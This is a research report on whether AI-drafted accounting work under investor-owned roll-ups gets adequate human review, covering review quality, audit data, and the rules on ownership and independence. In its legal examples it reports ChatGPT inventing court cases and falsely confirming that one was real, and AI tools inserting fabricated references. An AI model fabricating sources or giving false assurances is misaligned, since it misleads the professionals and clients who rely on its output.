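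BrainFacts describes a hiring experiment in which reminding people that they were responsible for the final decision made no difference. This doesn't prove that sign-off is useless, because a licence raises the stakes much more than a reminder does. But it is a reason not to expect reviewers to check work better just because their names are on it.

The remedies that look most promising all use some of the time that AI saves. In a simulation that *For the record* cites, clinicians spent 4.5 minutes editing each AI-drafted note. C4TBH reports an analysis of more than 146,000 patient message conversations, which concluded that AI drafts could add editing work in some cases. Early results from a British trial suggest that AI marking may save academics no time in the long run if they stay in charge, according to Times Higher Education's *Retaining human oversight of AI marking 'complex', trial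 finds* (2026). Tax preparation involves much more typing than these jobs, so AI can save more time there. A roll-up could probably use an independent list and some planted errors and still save time, although less than its pilot figures imply.

A reviewer who finds an error also needs the power to stop the work. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) proposes a framework in which effective oversight depends on whether errors are detectable, whether the overseer can identify them and whether the available interventions work. In *Social Influence Pressure on LLM Agents in Delegated Audit Judgment*, Wang (2026) cites an experiment in which an instruction from a partner led staff auditors to sign off on a higher balance for a materially misstated account. Wang tested nine AI models in the auditor's role, and none gave in significantly when the client asked for a lower estimate. The software may resist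 this kind of pressure better than a junior employee, but a partner can still overrule it.

### Sign-off that became a formality

People in the experiments tried to review the work, but the process at the health insurer Cigna left doctors almost no time to do so. ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported in 2023 that Cigna used a system called PxDx to compare the diagnosis on a claim with a list of tests and procedures that the company accepted for it. The system picked out mismatches, and a company doctor signed the denials in batches. "We literally click and submit," one former Cigna doctor told the reporters. Over two months in 2022, Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

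Cigna disputed this account, saying that PxDx was simple sorting technology, not AI, and that it affected payment for treatment patients had already received. The reports don't establish how many denials were wrong, but they show that a company can keep a licensed person's approval in a process while designing the screen and the workload so that the approval means very little. A roll-up that builds its own review software could do the same, though its incentives are different. Cigna saved money on every denial, whereas a tax firm gains only from the speed of review, not from a particular wrong figure.

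Some lawyers have signed court filings without reading the cases they cite. In *Mata v. Avianca*, a 2023 injury case in New York, Steven Schwartz used ChatGPT for legal research and produced a filing that cited six invented decisions. Schwartz was not admitted to practise in that court, so his colleague Peter LoDuca signed the filing, without looking up the cases. When Schwartz had doubts, he asked ChatGPT whether one of the cases was real, and it answered that it was.

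In *Lacey v. State Farm*, a 2025 insurance case in California, lawyers at two firms failed to catch errors made by AI. A lawyer at one firm used AI tools to make an outline and sent it to lawyers at K&L Gates, a large international firm, who put the material into a brief without checking it. About nine of the brief's 27 citations were wrong, and at least two of the cited cases did not exist. Michael Wilner, the retired judge handling the dispute, wrote that the citations had nearly persuaded him until he tried to look them up. Each firm could assume that the other had checked the citations, and the same risk arises when a shared service centre sends drafts to a local accountant.

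By late 2025, a database kept by the researcher Damien Charlotin listed more than 500 cases of invented material in court filings, many of them from people without a lawyer. Experts in AI can miss such errors too. Maxim Topaz, who develops healthcare AI at Columbia University, used an AI tool to polish a paper and missed a fabricated reference it had inserted, which the journal caught (Fortune, 2026).

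The lawyers in these cases worked in ordinary firms without outside investors and risked their own reputations, which weakens the idea that professional ownership is enough to ensure careful review. But the cases can't be used to calculate a failure rate, because nobody knows how many AI-assisted filings were sound. They also overrepresent the errors that are easiest to discover, since opponents in a lawsuit have a strong incentive to check citations and can easily prove that one is false.

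Deloitte Australia's error became public in a similar way. In 2025 the firm wrote a report for the Australian government on a computer system that penalizes welfare recipients. Christopher Rudge, an academic at the University of Sydney, noticed references to works that did not exist. Deloitte later disclosed that it had used a generative AI model, and said the report's recommendations were unaffected. According to Ninox's *The smarter the AI, the bigger the blind spot*, the firm agreed to a partial refund, and the report also contained a fabricated quotation from a federal court judgment.

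Deloitte belongs to its partners and has far more staff and technology than any firm that a roll-up is likely to buy. Its failure is therefore evidence against the claim that size and investment alone will fix review. The failure was in consulting work, which needs no licence, so it is weak evidence of how Deloitte checks its audits. But that work resembles the advisory work that acquired accounting firms are expanding.

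The failures at BF Borgers, a Colorado audit firm owned by Benjamin Borgers, involved neither AI nor outside investors. The firm had hundreds of listed clients. In May 2024 the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) found "deliberate and systemic failures" in audits and reviews used in more than 1,500 filings between January 2021 and June 2023. At least 75 percent of the filings that relied on the firm's work fell short of PCAOB standards. Staff copied the previous period's working papers and changed the dates. The papers recorded planning meetings that never took place and purported approvals from both Borgers and a second reviewer.

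The firm had so many clients that it was well above the threshold for yearly PCAOB inspections, yet the fraud continued for two and a half years. A licensed owner who wants volume badly enough can eliminate review without private equity's help and leave a file that looks complete. Because this was fraud, the case is a poor guide to how often honest firms skimp on review. Automation could make the same fraud easier, since software can write new, plausible working papers for every client instead of copying old ones. It could also make the fraud easier to detect, if the system records who opened each document and for how long, and the owner can't edit that record.

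## Do AI and larger firms find more errors than the review they replace?

AI and larger firms could well find more errors than the review they replace, because that review is often poor. But the strongest evidence that AI finds more errors comes from breast screening. In accounting, firms that do many audits of one kind tend to do them better, while studies of AI have mostly measured speed and detail.

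### How good existing review is

The U.S. Department of Labor's *Audit Quality Study* (2023) checked a random sample of 307 of the 86,863 employee benefit plan audits for 2020, comparing the auditors' working papers with professional standards. It estimated that 30 percent of all such audits had major deficiencies, meaning gaps serious enough to harm the audit as a whole.

Many of the gaps were checks the auditor had skipped. In 14 cases nobody had recalculated the contributions paid into the plan, and in 13 nobody had recalculated the benefits paid out. Software can easily do that arithmetic for every member of a plan, so automation ought to help, provided someone at the firm knows the audit needs these checks.

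Peer review rarely exposed the problem. Reviewers must examine at least one benefit plan audit at any firm that does them, yet 96 of the 105 deficient audits came from firms with a clean "Pass", and no firm in the sample had failed. Firms graded "Pass with Deficiencies" did do worse, with seven of their ten audits deficient, but reviewers hardly ever gave that grade. The American Institute of CPAs, which oversees the programme, argues that the grade describes a firm's whole practice and that one weak audit may not justify lowering it. Reviewers report individual problems privately to the firm's leaders, so a client choosing an auditor sees only the pass.

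Tax returns matter more than audits to most roll-ups, but nobody appears to have a comparable figure for returns prepared by licensed accountants. In 2014, investigators from the US Government Accountability Office posed as clients at 19 randomly chosen offices of tax preparation chains, and 17 of the 19 preparers calculated the wrong refund. Many preparers at these chains have no accounting licence, so licensed accountants probably do better, by an unknown margin.

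Britain's audit regulator, the FRC, has collected the reasons audit firms give for their own failures. Two common ones are relying too heavily on last year's work and bringing in senior reviewers too late to challenge much. AI could make the first problem worse if it drafts this year's work from last year's file. It helps with the second only if the firm uses the saved hours for earlier senior review.

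### Practices that do more of the same audit do it better

The Labor Department found a large difference between firms that audit many benefit plans and firms that audit few. The last column below covers members of the Quality Center, a voluntary programme that requires them, among other things, to put a partner in charge of the quality of their benefit plan audits.

| Plan audits the firm does in a year | Major deficiencies, 2011 | Major deficiencies, 2020 | Deficient audits by Quality Center members, 2020 |
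|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | 75.8% | 70.0% | 6 of 10 |
| 3–5 | 68.4% | 51.2% | 8 of 15 |
| 6–24 | 67.4% | 50.1% | 18 of 43 |
| 25–99 | 41.5% | 38.0% | 27 of 71 |
| 100 or more | 12.0% | 17.0% | 24 of 137 |

The smallest group's 2020 rate is based on only 20 audits, so the true figure could be anywhere from about 50 to 85 percent. The overall pattern is much more certain and appeared in both years.

This market has already consolidated, which makes it a useful test of the owners' case. Between 2011 and 2020, the number of firms auditing benefit plans fell from 7,330 to 4,300, and the share of audits done by firms in the top group rose from 42 to 55 percent. The overall deficiency rate fell from 39 to 30 percent. More than half of that drop was associated with audits moving to busier practices. The move accounts for about eight of the nine points if each group's deficiency rate is held at its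 2011 level, and about five if the rates are held at their 2020 levels.

It is harder to say that consolidation caused the gain. The table groups firms by the number of benefit plans they audit, not by staff, so a company with 2,000 accountants that audits two plans belongs in the top row. If ten firms that each audit two plans merge, the new group has 20 plan audits, but the audits don't improve if the same ten people do them as before. The gain probably requires moving the work to a specialist team. The most common deficiencies support this, because they were in areas specific to benefit plans, such as members' records and contributions, where a good general auditor may not know what to test.

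Specialists may also differ from generalists in ways other than volume. They can hire people who only audit plans, and a firm may win more plan audits because it does them well. Quality Center members did all 137 audits sampled in the top group, so membership could account for part of the difference, but not all of it. Even among members, the share of deficient audits falls from 60 percent in the smallest practices to 18 percent in the largest.

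British inspections show that size alone does not ensure good audits. In 2025–26, at least 89 percent of inspected audits at each of the Big Four (Deloitte, EY, KPMG and PwC) needed no more than limited improvements. The figure was only 50 percent at BDO, also one of the six largest firms, and 46 percent at firms outside the top six. But those smaller firms scored 92 percent when professional bodies inspected their other audits, mostly of private companies, charities and pension schemes. The FRC thinks the size and complexity of the audits may explain part of that gap. A roll-up that buys local firms and keeps their simple clients might therefore find less to fix than the headline rates suggest.

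### What AI has done in accounting firms so far

The most detailed field study of generative AI in accounting, by Jung Ho Choi of Stanford and Chloe Xie of MIT, combines a survey of 277 accountants with transaction records from 79 small and mid-sized firms. The records came from a company that sells AI accounting software. *Some good news for human accountants in the face of generative AI* (2025) reports their finding that accountants who used AI supported 55 percent more clients a week. Extensive users spent 8.5 percentage points less of their time on data entry, or about 3.5 hours in a 40-hour week, and AI users spent more time on quality assurance and talking to clients. If these results are right, at least some firms use part of the saved time for checking.

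The data entry savings are too small to explain the extra clients. Someone who serves 55 percent more clients in the same hours gives each about 35 percent less time, but the 3.5 hours saved on data entry are under 10 percent of the week. AI users billed more hours, and other tasks may have become faster too. But AI users may also have already differed from non-users, for instance by having simpler clients. In *Human + AI in Accounting* (2024), the registration of a planned experiment, Choi and Xie acknowledge that the firms in their data chose to use AI, which makes it hard to tell whether AI caused the differences.

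Their measures of quality also don't count errors directly. Firms using AI had 12 percent more separate accounts in their ledgers and closed their monthly books 7.5 days sooner. *AI Is Reshaping Accounting Jobs by Doing the "Boring" Stuff* (Murray, 2025) gives the example of splitting a broad category such as payroll into bonuses, benefits and meals. Clients can use that detail, but it doesn't make the entries correct. A firm could do better on both measures and still record a client dinner as a staff meal.

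In a small pilot experiment by Choi and Xie, randomly chosen participants who were given AI help categorized transactions faster and more accurately than the others. But MIT Sloan's *How generative AI can make accountants more productive* reports that, in field data, accountants tended to follow the AI even when it was uncertain and suggested diverging categories. Murray reports that junior staff were more likely than senior staff to accept output that the software had flagged as uncertain, and that audit and tax strategy were still largely untouched by AI. The surveys date from November 2024 and March 2025, and AI has improved greatly since.

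A 2022 study by Anastassia Fedyk and colleagues did use errors as an outcome. It measured AI investment by using more than 310,000 résumés to work out how many AI specialists the 36 largest audit firms employed during the 2010s. A one-standard-deviation increase in AI investment was associated with a 5 percent lower likelihood that a client would later restate its accounts. The same increase was associated with 0.9 percent lower audit fees and, after four years, 7.1 percent fewer accounting employees.

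That result applies mostly to older AI. In the 2010s, AI typically added a check to an auditor's work by picking out unusual transactions to examine, whereas software such as Tax AI writes a draft that the accountant must check. The number of specialists a firm employs has also become a poor measure of its AI use, because a ten-person practice can buy a capable product without hiring any.

The largest firms have adopted many more tools since then, often without finding out whether audits improved. KPMG, for example, has software that scores millions of entries and flags unusual ones, according to Accountancy Age's *Big accountancy firms fail to monitor AI's impact on audit quality* (2025). For its *Thematic Review* (2025), the FRC, Britain's audit regulator, asked the country's six largest audit firms how they approve and monitor automated tools. All six tested whether a tool worked as intended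 before releasing it, but none formally measured its effect on audit quality. They mainly counted how many teams used a tool, usually for licensing purposes.

A firm in that position can know that its software flags the right entries without knowing whether auditors do anything useful with the flags. The firms answered in 2024 and said they wanted to develop better monitoring, so some may have it by now. The FRC has since issued guidance on generative AI and AI agents in audits. ACCA's *FRC guidance on AI tools in audit engagements* notes that firms remain as accountable as before for the quality of the result.

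### A trial in which detection rose and workload fell

Swedish researchers have tested AI in breast screening with a much stronger design, randomly assigning about 106,000 women to one of two groups. In the ordinary group, two radiologists read every mammogram. In the AI group, software first gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. The software also marked suspicious areas on the higher-scoring images.

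An early analysis found that using AI in cancer screening cut the number of readings by 44 percent. Jessie Gommers and colleagues published the full results in The Lancet in January 2026. Screening caught 80.5 percent of cancers in the AI group and 73.8 percent in the ordinary group, and the AI group had no more false alarms.

Those percentages count a cancer as missed if it came to light after screening but before the next appointment. Radiologists in the AI group found 338 of 420 cancers at screening, and the other 82 appeared later. In the ordinary group, they found 262 of 355, and 93 appeared later. Most of the gain therefore came from the 76 extra cancers found at screening. The fall in later cancers, from 93 to 82, was small enough to be due to chance. Some of the extra cancers may have been growing so slowly that finding them early made little difference. Even so, the AI group did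 at least as well as two human readers, with far less reading by radiologists. No accounting study has shown a comparable result.

The radiologists in this trial examined the image itself and reached their own conclusion, with help from a score and some marks. An accountant using Tax AI instead starts from a return that the software has already filled in, and may anchor on its answers. The trial also saved work by reducing the number of second readings and keeping them for the cases most likely to contain cancer. It did not test giving each reader less time per case.

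A tax group could copy the Swedish design fairly closely. One accountant would work through every client's papers, software would score the returns for risk, and a second accountant would work through the riskiest tenth. The follow-up would be harder to copy. The researchers could count the cancers that radiologists missed without relying on the radiologists, because a missed cancer usually causes symptoms eventually, whereas a missed deduction may never be noticed.

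### The sudden fall in Big Four deficiencies

American inspection results might suggest that technology is improving audits on a large scale. In 2023, PCAOB inspectors found that 26 percent of the Big Four audits they examined lacked enough evidence for the auditor's opinion. The rate fell to 20 percent in 2024 and 8 percent in 2025. EY's rate fell from 37 to 5 percent in two years. Thomson Reuters reports that EY calls its record a "direct result" of a $1 billion investment in technology and talent, while Deloitte points to a "human-led, AI-powered approach".

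Both explanations involve software and people, and the timing makes generative AI an unlikely main cause. According to the PCAOB's *2025 Inspection Grant Thornton LLP* (2026), the inspected audits generally covered financial years ending in 2024. In spring 2024, Britain's largest firms were using generative AI only for chatbots and similar aids, not to gather audit evidence. Its use may have spread before auditors finished auditing the 2024 accounts, and older machine learning could have contributed. Better training and supervision could have produced the same improvement.

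George Kramer, who was a PCAOB lawyer for 12 years, suspects that the inspections themselves became more lenient. He calculates in *Are the Big Four Auditors' PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2026) that the 2025 rate would have been between 14 and 17 percent if earlier trends had continued. He puts the odds that random variation explains the Big Four's improvement at 1 in 14,000. Meanwhile, the SEC had replaced all but one of the PCAOB's board members and cut its budget.

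Kramer also describes how findings could disappear from inspection reports. An audit firm sees a draft of its report and has 30 days to contest it before the board. After the board approves the final version, the firm can ask the SEC to review it. The four reports on the 2024 inspections all had the same date, but those on the 2025 inspections were dated from 21 May to 22 July, with EY's last. Kramer reads this as a possible sign of disputes over the findings. He also notes that the PCAOB published a staff study of the earlier improvement but had published nothing similar on the later, much larger one. The process is confidential, and he concedes that his explanation is speculative.

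His odds make luck implausible, but they don't show whether the audits improved, the inspectors became more lenient, or the inspectors changed which audits they picked. Any of these could also explain the one-year drops at the other two large firms, where the rate fell from 60 to 34 percent at BDO and from 48 to 33 percent at Grant Thornton.

Britain offers a rough cross-check, because a different regulator inspects the same four networks there and the British firms get many of their tools from the global organization. Their results hardly changed in the latest year. This is only weak evidence that new shared tools didn't transform auditing, because the British firms were already scoring close to 90 percent or better, with little room to improve, and the American firms may have invested separately. Softer inspection could well explain the 8 percent figure, so the figure is not good evidence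 that AI finds more errors.

If technology is the cause, small firms would still need an owner who could pay for it. EY's $1 billion is about twice what Crete said in 2025 it would spend on buying accounting firms over two years. Thrive has since raised enough to spend that much on technology, but the technology would have to serve a business that mostly prepares tax returns.

### Why the measures disagree

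An inspection deficiency is a fault in the auditor's work, while a restatement corrects a fault in the client's accounts. Either can occur without the other, as these invented audits show.

| What happens | Does an error escape? | Would a full inspection find a deficiency? | Does the company restate? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The auditor never tests the stock count, but the client's figure is right. | No | Yes | No |
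| The auditor never tests the stock count, the figure is badly wrong, and a new finance chief notices. | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The auditor does every required test, but a skilful forgery hides a false sale. | Yes | No | Only if someone discovers the forgery |

PCAOB inspectors found 39 deficient audits at the six largest American firms in 2025, and the Center for Audit Quality, an industry body, counted one restatement among them. The other 38 sets of accounts may still contain errors. The PCAOB says its inspectors often can't tell, because they see the auditor's files and the company's public statements but not the company's own books.

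A deficiency rate also depends on which audits the inspectors choose. At Grant Thornton they picked 20 audits for their risk, five at random and two for a special team. All nine deficient audits were among the 20 picked for risk, so the firm's 33 percent rate is not a reliable estimate for all its audits. The PCAOB also warns that results may not be comparable between firms or years. The Labor Department's 30 percent is a better estimate of ordinary quality because it comes from a random sample.

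Restatements show that accounts were wrong, but only after someone has found the error and the company has admitted it. If auditors and inspectors both looked less hard, restatements could become rarer while the accounts got worse. This is a reason for caution about Fedyk and colleagues' result, although their study compared many firms over several years and a general decline in vigilance would not easily explain the result.

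Accuracy scores measure the software's output, usually before a professional has reviewed it. In bookkeeping, as in the tax tests, scores fall sharply when the whole job has to be right. *APEX-Accounting* (Benchek, Bennett and colleagues, 2026) tested nine AI models on 160 bookkeeping tasks, such as reconciling accounts and posting invoices. Accountants wrote about 14 pass-or-fail criteria per task on average. The best model, Claude Fable 5, met 56.4 percent of the criteria and got 20.1 percent of the tasks completely right at least once in eight attempts. No model got more than 2.6 percent of them completely right all eight times.

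Stronger models have come out since that test in July 2026, so the scores are out of date, but the gap between them still matters when reading a seller's claims. A firm with careful reviewers may do well with software that gets most items right, because people can fix the rest. If the firm plans to cut review, it needs to know the share of jobs the software gets entirely right every time.

Tax work has no good equivalent of the public measures used for audits. The closest thing to a restatement is an amended return, but a client who never learns of the mistake has no reason to file one.

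## What accounting rules let an acquirer decide

An acquirer can decide almost everything about how an accounting firm prepares tax returns and keeps books. It has less freedom with audits, because licensed accountants must own the audit firm, accept its clients and sign its opinions. But the acquirer often employs the staff and supplies the software used to produce those opinions, so how much control the auditors actually have over review depends heavily on a private contract.

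### How a deal splits a firm

An investor wants to buy 60 percent of a hypothetical American accounting partnership with ten partners and annual revenue of $20 million, including $3 million from audits. State law rules out a direct purchase because licensed certified public accountants (CPAs) must own a majority of any firm that does attest work, such as audits, as O'Bannon (2026) notes in *AICPA Seeks Feedback on Revised Ethics Guidance for Alternative Practice Structures*. The American Institute of CPAs (AICPA) and the association of state boards also publish a model law that requires owners without a licence to take an active part in the firm or an affiliate. In states that follow it, a passive fund can't directly buy even a 49 percent stake.

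The partners therefore use an alternative practice structure (APS). They set up a new company and move the tax and advisory clients into it, along with the employees, offices and software. The investor buys 60 percent of that company and the partners keep 40 percent. The old partnership keeps its licence and audit clients, and the licensed partners own all of it.

The audit firm now has $3 million of work and hardly any staff, so it leases the auditors back and buys other services from the new company under an administrative services agreement.

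How the two sides set that fee affects who gains from a thinner audit. Suppose the staff and services cost $2.2 million a year, and the audit firm pays cost plus 10 percent, or $2.42 million. If the new company cuts $200,000 of staff time, the fee falls to $2.2 million and the company's profit from the contract falls by $20,000. With a fixed fee of $2.42 million, the same cut raises its profit by $200,000, so the investor gains from thinner audits without owning any of the audit firm. Under cost-plus pricing, the saving goes to the audit partners, who at least risk their own licences.

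An audit partner can receive a share of the audit firm's profit and a salary from the new company, while also owning part of that company. If she owns 2 percent of it and buyers pay ten times annual profit, the $200,000 cut under a fixed fee adds $2 million to the company's value and $40,000 to her stake. This gives her a financial reason not to object to the cut, even though she is the person best placed to do so.

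European rules require approved auditors or audit firms to hold most of the voting rights in an audit firm and most of the seats on its board. Accountancy Europe notes that countries can't set the board requirement above 75 percent. Unless national law is stricter, an investor could therefore hold shares that carry much of the profit but few of the votes. An investor who wants more than half of the whole business has to leave the audit firm outside the holding company, much as in America.

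British law has a similar voting rule, and it has not stopped investors from buying into accounting firms. The private equity firm Cinven took a 60 percent stake in Grant Thornton's British business, in a deal that valued the business at about £1.5 billion. In The Irish Times' *Grant Thornton's UK boss defends private equity ownership* (2026), Malcolm Gomersall, who runs the business, says the new structure will improve audit quality because it brings more scrutiny. An investor will certainly scrutinize the firm's own accounts, but whether anyone examines its audit files more closely would depend on what the investor asks to see.

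Accountancy Europe also describes a platform model that would suit an AI-enabled roll-up. A central company owns the brand, technology and intellectual property, while each local firm keeps its own owners, licence and clients. The local firms pay the central company for services that can include training and quality management. An investor in the central company could then choose the software for dozens of licensed firms without owning any of them, and could also run the quality management system that is supposed to catch the software's mistakes.

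### Most tax work falls outside the ownership rules

Tax AI drafts returns for Current's accountants, and anyone may own a business that does this work. Tax preparation and bookkeeping are not attest work, so in an APS the investor-owned company handles them. The EU also sets no limits on who may own a firm that offers only bookkeeping, tax, payroll or advice, and national rules for these firms tend to be looser than those for audit firms.

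Elizabeth Almer, an accounting professor at Portland State University, told Bloomberg Government that these companies provide the same services as a public accounting firm but don't meet the legal definition of one. A client may not notice the difference because the two halves of a firm often share a name. In the United States, for example, Grant Thornton LLP and Grant Thornton Advisors LLC share a name, but only the LLP is a licensed CPA firm.

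State boards still supervise the accountants themselves. In its comments to the AICPA, the National Association of State Boards of Accountancy (NASBA, 2026) says the boards regulate all CPAs and their firms, in audits and in other services. A board can therefore discipline a CPA who approves a careless tax return. Since 2024, the AICPA's tax standards, which bind its members, have included a section on relying on tools, which requires accountants who use software to still apply professional judgement.

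But neither the boards nor the AICPA has the same power over the company that set the schedule. Suppose the company allows 20 minutes for a return that needs an hour, and the CPA misses the client's income from a second job. The board can take away her licence, but the company doesn't have an accounting licence.

Federal tax rules also give an individual, the preparer who signs a paid return, primary responsibility for its overall accuracy. That preparer doesn't need to be a CPA. An acquirer could therefore lawfully move final approval of simple returns from licensed accountants to cheaper staff, provided it did not mislead clients about who was doing the work.

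### Who controls the choices that set the depth of review

The table shows who normally makes each choice in an American APS. Individual contracts differ.

| Choice | For audits | For tax returns and bookkeeping |
|---|---|---|
| Staff numbers | The contract. The audit firm must have enough competent people, but the acquirer usually employs them. | The acquirer |
| Review hours | The licensee, often within a budget that depends on the contract | The acquirer |
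| Pay | The acquirer and the contract, with some legal limits for audit partners | The acquirer |
| Choice of AI tool | The licensee must judge whether it is suitable. The contract may settle who supplies it. | The acquirer |
| Client acceptance | The licensee | The acquirer |
| Sign-off | The licensee | The person who signs as preparer, with or without a licence |

The licensee's rights over an audit are strongest when the firm accepts the client and when a partner signs. In between, the acquirer's decisions about staff and software limit what the partner can do. If an audit needs 300 hours and the contract provides staff for 250, the partner can ask for more, do the remaining work herself, resign from the audit, or sign with less evidence. The law forbids only the last of these, and the contract determines how burdensome the other three are.

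A contract that protected review would let the audit firm demand extra hours at a price agreed in advance, hire outside staff if the acquirer had none to spare, and reject a tool it did not trust. It would also let audit partners decide pay and promotions on their teams. Audit partners have the most power to insist on these terms before the deal closes, but that is also when they have the most money at stake in closing it.

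Legal limits on pay are narrow. The SEC generally bars a partner who audits a listed company from earning a bonus for selling that company other services. But the partner may still earn more when the whole group's profit rises, including profit from shorter reviews.

### What the standards require of a reviewer

For an audit of a listed American company, the PCAOB's supervision standard makes one partner responsible for the engagement. That partner, with help from other senior staff, must tell team members what each procedure is for and have them report serious problems. Someone must then review the work and decide whether the team did and documented the procedures, whether the procedures met their purpose, and whether the results support the conclusions. Riskier areas and less experienced staff need closer supervision.

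The standard sets no minimum number of hours for a review. If a junior auditor tests 40 invoices, the reviewer must be satisfied that the tests were done properly and that the results support the conclusions in the file, but need not repeat all 40. An owner can therefore press for considerably faster reviews before anyone could say that the auditors had broken a rule, and the auditors would be the ones in breach, not the owner.

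The engagement quality review adds a second senior person, who can come from outside the firm. Except at some small firms, this reviewer can't have led either of the client's previous two audits. The reviewer questions the team about its most important judgements and reads selected documents, and the firm can't release its opinion without the reviewer's approval. The review works best at catching errors in areas someone already considers important. If software misreads a lease and the team never treated leases as a serious risk, the reviewer may have no reason to open that file.

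Audits of private companies, charities and pension plans follow the AICPA's standards instead, and these matter more to a roll-up that buys local firms. These standards also require the audit partner to direct, supervise and review the work. However, a second person must carry out a quality review only if a law, a regulation or the firm's own policy requires it. A group that wanted to cut costs might narrow that policy, although the decision belongs to the audit firm, which must show that its system still addresses the risks to quality.

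None of these standards has a special procedure for reviewing AI-drafted work. The supervision standard covers members of the engagement team, who are people. In practice, a working paper written by software has to count as the work of whoever used the software. That keeps a person responsible, but it doesn't settle how closely the next person should review the work. A supervisor adjusts the amount of review to a junior's knowledge and skill, and it isn't obvious how to do that for a system that can summarize a 200-page contract correctly and then use the wrong year's figure.

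In 2024 the PCAOB amended its rules to cover software that analyses electronic data, effective for audits of financial years beginning on or after 15 December 2025. If a program picks out 200 unusual entries from two million, the auditor must investigate whether those entries point to a misstatement or a weak control. The amendments are better suited to tools that add a check than to agents that write the first draft of the audit file. They don't specify how many of the other entries an auditor should examine in case the program missed something.

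International auditing standards go a little further. Their explanatory material on managing an individual audit lists automation bias, the tendency to trust machines too easily, as a danger to professional scepticism, but it gives the audit partner no test for whether the team has shown that bias.

Christina Ho, who served on the PCAOB's board, has criticized it for failing to give substantive guidance on AI, according to Gibson Dunn's *Accounting Firm Quarterly Update* (2026). In June 2026 the PCAOB began letting audit firms ask its staff how the standards apply. The staff won't answer hypothetical questions, or ones that depend on an auditor's judgement, such as whether the evidence in a file is sufficient. A firm that asks whether one accountant's check of an AI-drafted file is enough may well get no answer. The staff answer by conference call and don't plan to publish their answers,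 although they may publish guidance on common questions.

### The AICPA's new independence rules

The AICPA's existing rules for an APS date from 2000, when the typical investor was a public company. In March 2025 its ethics committee published a discussion paper, which drew 36 letters, and on 29 December it released a full draft. Knickrehm (2026) explains the draft from the investors' side in *AICPA Proposes Significant Changes To Ethics Rules Governing Private Equity Investments*.

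Auditor independence means the auditor has no financial or personal tie to a client that could bias its opinion. Private equity makes this harder to check because one investment manager may control dozens of companies. Suppose a manager's first fund controls an accounting group and its second fund controls a dental chain. Under the draft, the group's audit firm generally couldn't audit the dental chain. The restrictions are looser when the manager has significant influence over the accounting group but doesn't control it. The audit firm also couldn't audit the fund that invested in the group, or the fund's managers.

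A board member of the investor-owned company who has authority over an individual audit partner's pay would automatically become a "covered member", subject to personal independence rules. That person couldn't own shares in the partner's audit client, for example. The firm would have to assess other people in the partner's chain of command case by case. Clients would also have to be told which of the two companies provides each service.

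The draft's definition of a network firm matters most for AI-enabled roll-ups. It would place the audit firm and the investor-owned company in one network, with the same independence duties. An investor that controls the group would join the network only if it also cooperates with the firm to improve the firm's ability to provide professional services. A private equity owner that only invests and advises on budget and strategy would remain outside the network.

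Thrive Holdings would have trouble qualifying for that exemption because it builds software for its accountants and OpenAI's engineers work inside the acquired firms. Without the exemption, Thrive Holdings would have to be independent of the companies that its accounting group audits. An ordinary fund that had no part in the software could avoid that requirement and still press for a smaller budget, which may do more than the software to shorten review. Knickrehm writes that the AICPA regards investors' part in decisions on strategy, budgets and pay as a heightened threat of "undue influence". Under the draft, firms would have to judge whether such threats are at an acceptable level in any relationship that it doesn't prohibit.

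These rules would reduce a firm's conflicts of interest with its audit clients, but they would not set how many reviewers or hours the firm must use. An audit firm could be fully independent of every client and still do hurried audits. Tax preparation for people who are not audit clients would hardly change.

AICPA's *Comment Letters — Alternative Practice Structures* (2026) lists the 81 letters the committee received from state boards, accounting firms and others. Respondents disagreed in part about how detailed the rules should be. New York's society of CPAs questioned the need for such a long and prescriptive document (NYCPA, *Comments on Professional Ethics Division Exposure Draft*). The Texas society supported the proposals overall but wanted clearer independence requirements that firms could apply consistently to all attest work, not only audits (TXCPA, *PSC Comments on Proposed AICPA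 Code Revisions Addressing Alternative Practice Structures*, 2026).

State regulators' more basic complaint was that the earlier discussion paper did not address the pressure on CPAs to meet investors' demands. Both complaints have some merit, because detailed rules on ownership links are expensive for a small firm to follow and are the easiest kind to satisfy on paper without reducing the pressure on an audit partner.

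The comments led the committee to plan a second draft. In August 2026 it discussed revising the network definition again and adding a ban on audit clients investing in the firms that audit them, according to the Journal of Accountancy's *PEEC to continue discussions on alternative practice structures*. On 3 November the AICPA asked for feedback on revised guidance, so the rules are not final. The December draft gave firms a year to comply after adoption. If the final version does the same, deals closing now will fall under the 2000 rules until at least late 2027.

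### The SEC and the PCAOB

Audit firms with listed clients must also meet the SEC's independence rules, which define an accounting firm broadly enough to include its parents and associated entities. In August 2022 Paul Munter, then the SEC's acting chief accountant, warned firms considering a restructuring that an investor might fall within that definition. If it did, a loan from the investor to one of the firm's listed audit clients could end the auditor's independence. Large investors therefore have a strong reason to track their holdings, but these rules, like the AICPA's draft, have little effect on how much time reviewers get.

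The PCAOB's new quality control standard, QC 1000, applies more directly to the acquirer's decisions because it covers the system a firm uses across all its audits, including how it finds competent staff, chooses technology and monitors finished work. A firm must identify and respond to risks to audit quality, evaluate the system every year and report the result to the PCAOB. Leasing all its staff from an investor-owned company and using that company's software is an obvious risk for an audit firm to consider.

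Gibson Dunn gives the standard's starting date as 15 December 2026, a year later than first planned. In June 2026 the PCAOB proposed loosening it, in order to cut costs and bring it closer to other quality standards. Several of the changes would affect firms in an APS:

| Subject | QC 1000 as adopted | Proposed change |
|---|---|---|
| Registered firms that do no audits under PCAOB standards | They must design a system, though not operate it. | No such duty |
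| Firms that audit more than 100 listed companies | They need an outside check on their quality control. | No outside check, or one only for firms with more than 500 |
| People in key quality roles | They must belong to the firm. | Qualified outsiders can take some roles, and several people can share one. |
| A fault found in one audit | The firm must consider whether other audits have a similar fault. | Only if the fault led or could lead to too little evidence or a wrong conclusion |

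The change to key roles could help a small audit firm hire an expert it can't afford full-time. It might also make it easier to give one of those roles to someone whose main employer is the acquirer. Much would depend on whether that person could criticize the acquirer's software without harming their career.

The last row also matters because of shared software. If a program leaves an item out of one audit file, it has probably left it out of others, and the quickest way to find the other omissions is to search every audit that used the program. Under the proposal, firms would still have to look when the fault was serious, but they could ignore a pattern of small faults, which is often the earliest sign that a tool is unreliable.

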